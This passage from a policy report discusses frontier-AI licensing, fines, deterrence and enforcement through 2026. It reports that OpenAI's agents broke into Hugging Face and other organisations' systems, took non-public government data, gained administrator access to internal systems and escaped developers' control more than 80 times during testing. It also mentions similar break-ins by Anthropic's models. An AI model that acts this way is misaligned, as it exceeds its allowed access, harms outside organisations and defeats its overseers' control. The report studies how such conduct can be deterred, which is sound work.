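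The licence would expire after a set time, and the authority could stop a developer by not renewing it. This works better than sending a signal to switch the chip off, which the owner could block because they control the chip's connections. Blocking messages would not help once the licence had run out. Several governments could also share control if the chip accepted only licences signed by all or most of them.

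Such a system would prevent some breaches instead of punishing them, but it has technical weaknesses. A developer could move a trained model to ordinary chips and continue training it there. The developer could also build a large system from smaller models that each stayed under the limit, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to perform worse than a single large model. They are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions may be less secure and able to enforce only simple rules.

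Petrie and colleagues also worry about the political risk. If chips needed a licence for all work, whoever issued the licences could shut down anyone's computers. They suggest that a chip should always allow some harmless tasks, such as work on a small cluster or running models already approved as safe. That would protect owners, but officials might not be able to fix a mistake in the list of permitted tasks, because they could not force owners to install an update.

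Even if the chips worked perfectly, they could only enforce a decision. Officials would still need a way to judge whether a training run was safe enough to allow.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine that difficulty in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), named after the US Food and Drug Administration. *Certified Safe* quotes them as saying that approval works in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks", which AI doesn't fit well. In a typical drug trial, researchers decide beforehand which outcome to measure, then compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Thousands may take part. The FDA also has decades of records on how drugs cause harm, so its statisticians can often estimate how likely a new drug is to cause problems such as heart trouble.

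People use a frontier model for thousands of tasks, so it has no single purpose that a trial could measure. The worst dangers come from rare events or from users trying to cause harm. Aviation officials can require that the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch be no more than 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with any confidence.

Writing a complete list of requirements is just as hard. Officials may assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem. Several small failures can also combine into a disaster that no single requirement was meant to prevent. *Certified Safe* accepts these objections and rates both writing the requirements and proving that a model meets them as deep problems. It replies that officials may not need exact probabilities. They could require a company to reduce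 a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as long as the remaining risk was not clearly unacceptable. A company that wanted quick approval would also have a reason to invent better tests.

The history of drug approval offers some support for requiring permission before testing methods are ready. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its manufacturer had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not toxicity, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject one. It did not lengthen that period or require evidence that drugs worked until 1962, so the FDA spent decades with weaker powers than it has now. However, the first laboratory to test the elixir for toxicity found the poison, and AI regulators have no single test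 that will reliably reveal what is dangerous in a frontier model.

Carpenter and Ezell also identify an advantage that doesn't depend on good tests. A drug company needs approval for its future products, so even a profitable one has a strong reason to behave well toward the agency. This should apply at least as strongly to AI developers, whose models fall behind the frontier within a year or so and who would soon need approval for new ones. They also point out that companies test more when the agency's standard is higher than their own.

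In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) also question whether a rule would reduce the harm it is meant to prevent. In a widely reported study, chatbots helped students without scientific training find out how someone might cause a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argue that if a model adds little to what people can already look up, officials might do more good by controlling laboratories and raw materials.

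That is a sensible test for any licence condition, but their example used the chatbots of 2023. Reading Wikipedia would not give anyone the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Controls on laboratories and on models can also work together. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences even if frontier models need licences.

### Staff, delay and established companies

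A licensing agency would need people who could challenge a developer's tests. The aviation service that certifies aircraft has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with about 9% of people with doctorates generally. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the article by Guha and colleagues, warns that creating a dedicated agency and agreeing on standards could take months or years.

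*Certified Safe* replies that a small agency could cope because it would review few models. The agency could also hire academics for particular projects and charge companies fees. Such fees cover more than half of the FDA's spending on the safety of medical products. But applications could increase quickly as more models pass 10^26 operations. Raising the threshold would reduce the agency's work, but it would also let more models with dangerous abilities through without review, because developers need less computing power to produce those abilities as training methods improve. The paper rates this as another deep problem.

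A related difficulty is that approval could be too slow. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one or two years. At that pace, an agency could spend months on each application, but not if it had to reassess every update. American companies might then lose their lead over foreign rivals while waiting for approval, which the paper also considers a deep problem. Some people blame a similar burden for the decline of nuclear power in the United States, although others point to stagnant demand for electricity.

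Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. Large firms can pay for more tests and lobbyists, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that companies with many products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. Stanford HAI adds that licensing could hold back useful safety research by groups with little money. *Certified Safe* calls the burden on new companies a shallow problem that subsidies could solve.

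This seems too optimistic. A subsidy can pay for tests, but a new company would still wait longer for permission than rivals whose methods the officials already knew. The objection is strongest against a low threshold, which would cover universities and small firms. A company able to pay for a frontier training run can usually afford an application, so a high threshold, fixed deadlines and an exemption for small-scale research would remove much of the problem. These measures would not stop large developers from trying to influence the requirements.

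### The charge that the 2023 proposal was too weak

Many critics think licensing would go too far, but others think the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues was too weak. One critic objected to its example of a company that faces the harshest penalties only after repeatedly defying a regulator, arguing that even a single breach would be unacceptable if a model could kill huge numbers of people. The critic wanted the government to oversee training runs, with rules on when a developer must stop one.

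Justin Bullock, one of the paper's authors, replied that no system can guarantee perfect compliance, and that the aim was to have ordinary regulation in place before models became that dangerous. Anderljung agreed that something like licensing would be needed for releases and ideally for the riskiest training runs. He suggested that cloud companies could check whether customers buying large amounts of computing power had a licence. But he worried about imposing requirements that were still undeveloped, and he valued a proposal that people from many organisations could support.

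A licence can prevent a catastrophe, which a fine would do little to remedy, but only if officials can recognise a dangerous model. The tests they would use are the weakest part of every licensing proposal. Without reliable tests, officials must either approve some dangerous models or refuse many safe ones.

### Government review in 2026

None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a licence. New York makes large developers register, but a company doesn't need the state's approval to train or release a model. The EU doesn't license frontier models either, although it can restrict one after release.

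The federal government has moved towards reviewing AI models before release, but without requiring a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory.

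Trump's executive order on AI is mainly about hacking. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to decide which models the order would cover, using a classified test of hacking ability. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the order was meant only for models with a major advance in that ability, not for "incremental version numbers", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

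Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which looks like such an incremental version, judging by its number. Washenko (2026) commented in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, "So much for voluntary review." Officials approved customers case by case, and their criteria were unclear, according to Kundu (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that cooperating was the quickest way to a wider release.

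The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions (Outlook Business, *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*). On 8 July the Commerce Department cleared the model for general release. Until then, only about 20 vetted partners could use it, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

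This was in effect a deployment licence. It is good evidence that a government can review a frontier model in weeks and that a leading developer will wait for the result. It is weaker evidence that the review made anyone safer, because the public doesn't know what would have led officials to refuse. Eight days after the clearance, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that OpenAI later traced to GPT-5.6 Sol and its unreleased model. The break-in came from an internal test, and a review of the public product could easily miss the risks of such tests.

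A formal licence would have some advantages over this arrangement, because Congress could require published conditions, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Without these requirements, officials can favour some companies and punish others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the order's provision on choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

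An official said in August that the administration had finished its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a law requiring the center to test the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI was motivated by both real concern about safety and business interests, since such tests would favour large companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Compulsory testing becomes licensing only if officials can block a release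 when the results are bad. The bill Senate negotiators have been discussing would give them that power.

Any such law would face challenges in court. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the US Constitution and administrative law could limit model licensing. They conclude that the First Amendment's free speech protections may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but do not rule out regulation. An agency would also need clear authority for its decisions, another reason a licensing requirement passed by Congress would be legally stronger than an informal request from the White House.

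Some members of Congress want to go beyond licensing. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain warning traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

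## Setting penalties that deter

Where the law requires no licence, a developer can break a safety rule and deal with the authorities later. A company tempted to do so will compare what it gains with what it expects to lose, and lawmakers can raise the expected loss by setting a larger fine. Under the laws in force in 2026, the maximum fine for one violation ranges from $1 million in California to more than $1 billion in the EU for a developer with large enough revenue.

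### When a fine deters

Let *g* be what the developer gains by breaking the rule, such as the cost of a test it skips or the extra sales from releasing a model a month early. Let *F* be the fine, and *p* the probability that the developer ends up paying it. The developer keeps the gain either way, so on average the breach is worth *g* − *p* × *F*. A company that cares only about money has no reason to break the rule if this comes to zero or less, which gives the basic condition for deterrence:

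*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

The probability *p* depends on detection, proof and successful prosecution. If officials notice a quarter of breaches, can prove half of those, and take 80% of the provable cases to court and win, *p* is only 10%. The fine then has to be at least ten times the gain. The company acts on its own estimate of *p*, so a large fine will not deter managers who are sure that nobody will find out.

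Exposure can also cost a company customers, staff and investors, even if no fine follows. Let *R* be the value of that lost business and *q* the probability that the breach becomes public. The condition becomes:

*p* × *F* + *q* × *R* ≥ *g*

*q* is often higher than *p*, because a journalist can publish a story without winning a lawsuit. But *R* is hard to estimate, and may be small if customers think every developer has the same problem. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, a company spokesman said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Customers who believe this have little reason to switch to a competitor.

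### The fines in the laws

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Bill |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
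| California SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, 30% for later ones | Vetoed in 2024 |

California's fine applies only to large developers and depends on the severity of the violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four violations that can lead to a fine: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own safety framework. The New York law lists almost the same violations.

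California and New York both reduced their fines before the rules were final. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, one of several changes made in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley.

New York has a separate, much smaller fine for failing to register. The text from the New York State Senate bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Violators face a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus their unpaid share of the state office's costs.

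The European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million alternative matters for any company with turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million. Without it, a well-funded developer with nothing to sell would face almost no fine.

SB 1047 avoided that problem by basing its largest fines on the cost of training. It reserved them for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation. But the fine would have shrunk as training got cheaper, even if the model was just as dangerous.

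### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $50 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model earlier. Both figures are invented, and the example leaves out reputational loss. A fine would deter the breach only if the probability of having to pay it were at least the gain divided by the fine.

| Fine | Amount | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
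| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter, even if the fine is certain |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter, even if the fine is certain |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | Cannot deter, even if the fine is certain |
| RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 56% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | About 3% |

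The $90 million figure for a repeat violation comes from PYMNTS. The penalty's deterrent effect depends on how long the violation lasts. At $3 million a day, the fine would take 17 days to exceed the $50 million gain, even if the company were sure to be fined. A company that skipped a test before release might argue that it committed one violation on one day, so the bill would work best if it specified when such a violation ends.

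The risk to its reputation could deter a company when California's fine alone would not, but only if the potential loss were large. Suppose the public has a 30% chance of learning about the skipped step, and the state has a 10% chance of imposing its $1 million fine. Obeying the rule would be the better choice only if the company expected exposure to cost it more than about $166 million in lost business.

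The fines in the two state laws are also tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, which works out to more than $1 million every eight minutes.

A percentage fine keeps up with a growing company better than a fixed one, but with a delay. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, a fine imposed in 2026 would be far below 3% of the company's current revenue.

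The smaller state fines can still deter breaches that save little money and are easy to detect. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, and anyone can check whether it has done so. A $1 million fine is probably enough to make a developer publish its framework, but it is far too small to make the developer delay a valuable release to run another test the framework requires.

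The total also depends on how a court counts violations. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If all 80 were separate violations of SB 53, which nobody has established, the maximum would be $80 million. If a court treated them as one continuing failure to follow a framework, the maximum could be $1 million. A legislature that relies on fines per violation should therefore say whether each model, each day or each missed step counts as a separate violation.

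### Catching more breaches or punishing them harder

A $500 million fine with a 10% chance of being paid has the same expected cost as a $100 million fine with a 50% chance. The larger fine is cheaper for a legislature, because raising a fine costs nothing, while raising the chance of catching violators means paying inspectors every year. The economist Gary Becker set out this trade-off in 1968.

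Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show mathematically why the two choices can affect honest people differently. Their model describes institutions such as lenders, admissions offices and tax authorities, which judge people partly on verifiable claims. It is not about AI labs.

In their example, an applicant values acceptance at 1 and can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Exaggerating their assets costs 0.2, but an applicant caught lying loses the acceptance and incurs a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the institution detects 5% of lies, the expected loss is 0.1, so lying costs 0.3 in total and the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.8, lying costs 1 in total, and the applicant earns the credential. Detecting 20% would have been enough, because the expected loss would then equal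 the 0.4 that lying saves.

This is the same condition as before, with the saving from lying in place of *g* and everything the liar loses in place of *F*. The model also includes mistakes in which the institution wrongly accuses honest applicants. Once checks are frequent enough to stop people lying, more checks only produce more false accusations. The best amount of checking is therefore the least that makes lying unprofitable.

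Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that an institution prefers harsher penalties and fewer checks than society does when it does not bear the harm of false accusations, because checks cost money. In one version of the model, the harm of a false accusation rises with the square of the penalty. The best penalty then does not depend on how much people gain by cheating, so the right response to more profitable cheating is to detect more of it.

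This supports spending more on inspectors and audits as the commercial value of an early release rises, but the comparison with AI has limits. In the model, people know the chance of detection and act once. A frontier developer deals with the same officials for years and can afford good lawyers, so a false accusation will probably hurt it less than it would a loan applicant. That weakens the case for keeping penalties low.

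Another of the model's results seems easier to apply. Someone with several ways to cheat stops only when all of them are unprofitable. If officials got better at noticing skipped tests, a developer might run the tests but describe the results misleadingly, or decide that a serious failure did not count as an incident. Raising the fine for every kind of breach would make all these options less appealing, unless the chance of detecting one of them was close to zero. At a detection rate of one in a thousand, the fine would have to be $50 billion to offset a $50 million gain.

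Europe's early experience suggests that even a well-known incident may not quickly lead to a fine. In December the Commission said it had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about their models' break-ins and was assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based partly on Bloomberg's sources. Those sources said formal proceedings might begin in December or January, and that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the AI Act's research exemptions.

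Politics may also lower the probability of a fine. Newsit notes that an investigation could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Even a fine of 3% of turnover will deter a developer less if it expects its government to intervene.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

A company cannot pay more in fines than it has. Limited liability also means that shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so if a catastrophe bankrupts the company, their loss is the same however much damage the catastrophe does.

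Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, even if a fine is certain to follow the disaster. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would cost far less than the expected harm, but the company would expect to lose less by taking the risk. Raising the fine above $100 billion would not change this, and damages in tort have the same limit.

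Lawmakers can reduce this problem by punishing the failure to take a precaution, whether or not harm follows. The fine then only has to outweigh what the company gained by skipping the precaution, which is usually much less than the damage from a catastrophe. If skipping the precaution saves $50 million and officials catch half of such breaches, a fine of $100 million is enough. SB 53 takes this approach in principle, since a company can owe a fine for breaking its framework even if nobody is harmed, but the law's $1 million maximum is too low.

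Poor detection can make the fine needed for deterrence too large to collect. If officials catch only one breach in 1,000, the $50 billion fine needed to offset the $50 million gain would bankrupt many companies before they paid it in full. Companies with few assets are the hardest to deter with fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same pattern in their model, where the people who lose least from being caught are the last to stop cheating when an institution checks everyone at the same rate.

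A fine may do little to deter a desperate company, even one that could pay it. A start-up that will run out of money unless it releases a model this month may lose everything by obeying a rule that delays the release. Officials need some way to stop such a release, such as withdrawing the company's licence.

### Honest mistakes and disclosure

Fines deter less when officials sometimes punish companies that obeyed the rules. Let *e* be the probability that an innocent company pays the fine by mistake. Obeying the rule then costs *e* × *F* on average, and breaking it costs *p* × *F*. The fine deters only if the difference covers the gain:

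(*p* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *g*

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by breaking a rule, and officials have a 10% chance of fining a guilty company. If they never fine an innocent one, a fine of $500 million is enough to deter the violation. If they also have a 4% chance of fining an innocent company, the fine has to rise to about $833 million, and an innocent company would lose about $33 million on average.

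Mistakes are most likely where the rule is vague. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident met California's definition of a critical safety incident. A $1 billion fine for getting that question wrong would punish a company for a reasonable reading of the law. It would also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks.

Some laws protect companies that make honest mistakes. The EU can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and California does not treat a statement as false or misleading if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. These protections lower *p* because officials must prove what the company knew. Lawmakers could also use smaller fines for doubtful breaches and reserve the largest for clear violations, such as releasing a model that the developer knew had failed a required test.

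Heavy fines can also discourage disclosure. A large developer in California might have to report an incident that reveals it broke its own framework. If it reports the incident, it might pay up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it hides the incident and officials find out, it might pay that fine plus up to $1 million for failing to report. If the state always imposes the maximum, hiding the incident is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

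The solution is to fine a company much less for a breach it reports itself. A company will report if that fine is no more than the fine for hiding the breach multiplied by the chance of being caught. If officials discover 20% of hidden breaches and the fine for hiding one is $100 million, the fine for a reported breach can be as high as $20 million. The expected fine is $20 million either way, so the discount does not weaken deterrence, and officials learn about the problem sooner.

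California's Attorney General could encourage prompt reporting by seeking smaller penalties from companies that do it, but the $1 million maximum limits the extra penalty for hiding a breach. The EU has more room to penalize concealment. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information can lead to a fine on its own, so a company can't escape the risk of a fine by withholding evidence of a breach.

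### Sanctions other than fines

Publishing the names of companies that break the rules, as Anderljung and colleagues propose, is cheap, and it increases the reputational loss *R* even if the company has no cash. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public can see who is missing, but this will help only with registration. Customers would learn much more from a notice that named the company, the promise it broke and the model involved.

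Corrective orders require a company to change what it does. A developer that can easily pay a fine may still dislike an order to repeat its tests or isolate them properly, and such an order also addresses the danger directly. In California's suit against OpenAI, the Associated Press reports, Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from what the state calls risky conduct. According to CBS News, the legal grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both broader than SB 53.

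Taking back the profit from a violation works well only alongside a fine. If a company loses its gain when caught but pays nothing more, it can break the rule and at worst end up where it started. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, deterring the company requires a fine equal to the gain, on top of taking the gain back. Courts would also struggle to work out how much of an AI company's profit came from one unsafe test.

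RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's AI office limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop dangerous activities or restrict a model's use in the state, according to StateScoop. A limit on computing power is a promising sanction because officials could adjust it to the danger and apply it to a company with no revenue. But they would need to know how much computing power the company was using, possibly in data centres far from New York.

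Shutting a company or product out of a market can cost a developer much more than a fine. In August 2026, the EU gained the power to restrict access to general-purpose models from any company that offers them there, wherever it is headquartered. New York's new, narrower law on chatbots that act as companions to children allows penalties that include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

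Market exclusion is hard to carry out because it also harms the developer's customers. A hospital that uses a model to write patient notes has done nothing wrong, so the developer may doubt that officials would cut the hospital off. Officials could make the threat more believable by restricting only the unsafe model or its most dangerous functions, and by giving customers time to switch.

A penalty that deters a company may not deter the manager who decides when to release a model, because the manager may earn a large bonus for an early release while the shareholders pay the fine. Sanctions on individuals can address this problem. Anderljung and colleagues discuss one such sanction, a ban on serving as a company director. The ban falls on the executive personally, whereas a company can reimburse an executive's fine unless the law forbids it. Requiring officers to certify filings personally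 would make it easier to show who was responsible.

Criminal liability goes further, because it can send managers to prison. American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees in 2017 for their part in the company's emissions fraud. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so criminal charges suit deliberate lies to a regulator much better than disputed judgements about whether a model was safe. If engineers could go to prison for an honest mistake about a new technology, they would have good reason to keep quiet about what went wrong.

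## Choosing who enforces: agencies, attorneys general, private verifiers and courts

A legislature can give the job of enforcing AI safety rules to a specialised agency, an attorney general (a state's chief lawyer, elected in most American states), government-licensed private companies, or people who sue over harm they suffered. These enforcers differ in how much they know about AI and in whom they answer to.

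| Enforcer | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agency | Can hire permanent technical staff | Exposed to political pressure over budgets and trade | Quick to ask questions, slower to punish | Can demand documents and test models |
| Attorney general | Mostly lawyers, who hire experts for a case | Free of the developers, but often facing voters | Can sue within months, but a judgment may take years | Subpoenas, then evidence the court orders a company to hand over |
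| Private verifier | Specialists | Usually paid by the companies it checks | Can follow a model while the company builds it | Whatever access the law or a contract gives |
| Private plaintiff | Hires experts for a case | Pursues its own claim, which may not match the public interest | Usually acts after harm | Very little until a court orders disclosure |

### A specialised agency: the EU AI Office

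The AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Those rules had already applied for a year, which the office spent discussing compliance with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls these discussions the first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The powers run in rough order of severity:

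1. **Information request.** The office asks a developer for documents or answers and sets a deadline.
2. **Model evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer must give them access.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also accept the developer's own commitments and make them binding.
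4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can limit a model's availability in the EU or have the developer take it off the market.
5. **Fine.** The Commission can fine the developer.

A fine can come earlier than its place in the list suggests, for example if a developer obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

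In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, whether independent experts evaluate them and how they monitor them after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set.

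On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had announced no formal proceeding by early December, when it said it was assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. So the investigation Euronews reported in October seems to have been this exchange of questions and answers.

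The EU AI Office is cautious partly because of its staff numbers. It has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

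The office can also draw on outside knowledge. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and can warn it about particular models. Businesses that build products on a frontier model can report its developer through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These businesses may notice failures that the developer has kept quiet about, but those that depend on the developer have reason to stay on good terms with it.

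The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let it check a developer's results without relying on the developer or a contractor, which no American state can do. This will matter most for companies such as Meta, which has not signed the code of practice and so has not agreed to the detailed procedures that other developers follow.

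Political pressure is harder to fix than a shortage of staff. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission before August, urging it to use its new powers anyway. One signatory, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

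Four months in, the office has asked questions and announced no penalties. Its caution is reasonable, because companies will probably challenge its first decisions in court. But if a review takes half a year, the developer may have replaced the model before the review ends.

New York put its frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is cheaper than creating a separate agency. The department's examiners already know how to read confidential records from banks and insurers, although they will need colleagues who understand AI. Developers fund the office, so it depends less on the state budget. However, the Attorney General is the one who sues developers that violate their safety frameworks or fail to report incidents, so the office's specialists will have to persuade the Attorney General's lawyers that a breach is worth pursuing. The Attorney General's new AI unit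 may make that easier.

### An attorney general: California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, moved faster than the EU. In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of the month he sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

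The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

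The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the safety, health or property of a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing. Courts disagree about how broadly this doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing.

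Beyond its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta has since cited 80 incidents in public. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed attacks.

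#### Why the suit relies on general law

Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, and IBTimes UK's account of the complaint does not mention the law. One likely reason is that lawyers disagree about whether the incident met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it could easily fail. Another is that Bonta would need to identify a sufficiently specific promise in OpenAI's safety framework to show that the company broke it.

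SB 53's penalty section also provides only for fines, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to change its conduct. Bonta is asking for such orders, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications. Bonta's claim about misleading safety statements could therefore bring far larger penalties than his claim about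 the attacks.

The order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than either. To write it, a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, and someone would then have to check that OpenAI complied. A court can appoint an expert monitor, but it would in effect be creating a small regulator for a single company.

#### OpenAI's reply and the evidence

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles the company out and pointed to a technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

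The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic found three similar break-ins by its own models. Attorneys general cannot supervise a whole industry by choosing one case at a time. But a state has to begin with one case, and OpenAI's incident was the largest that anyone had made public.

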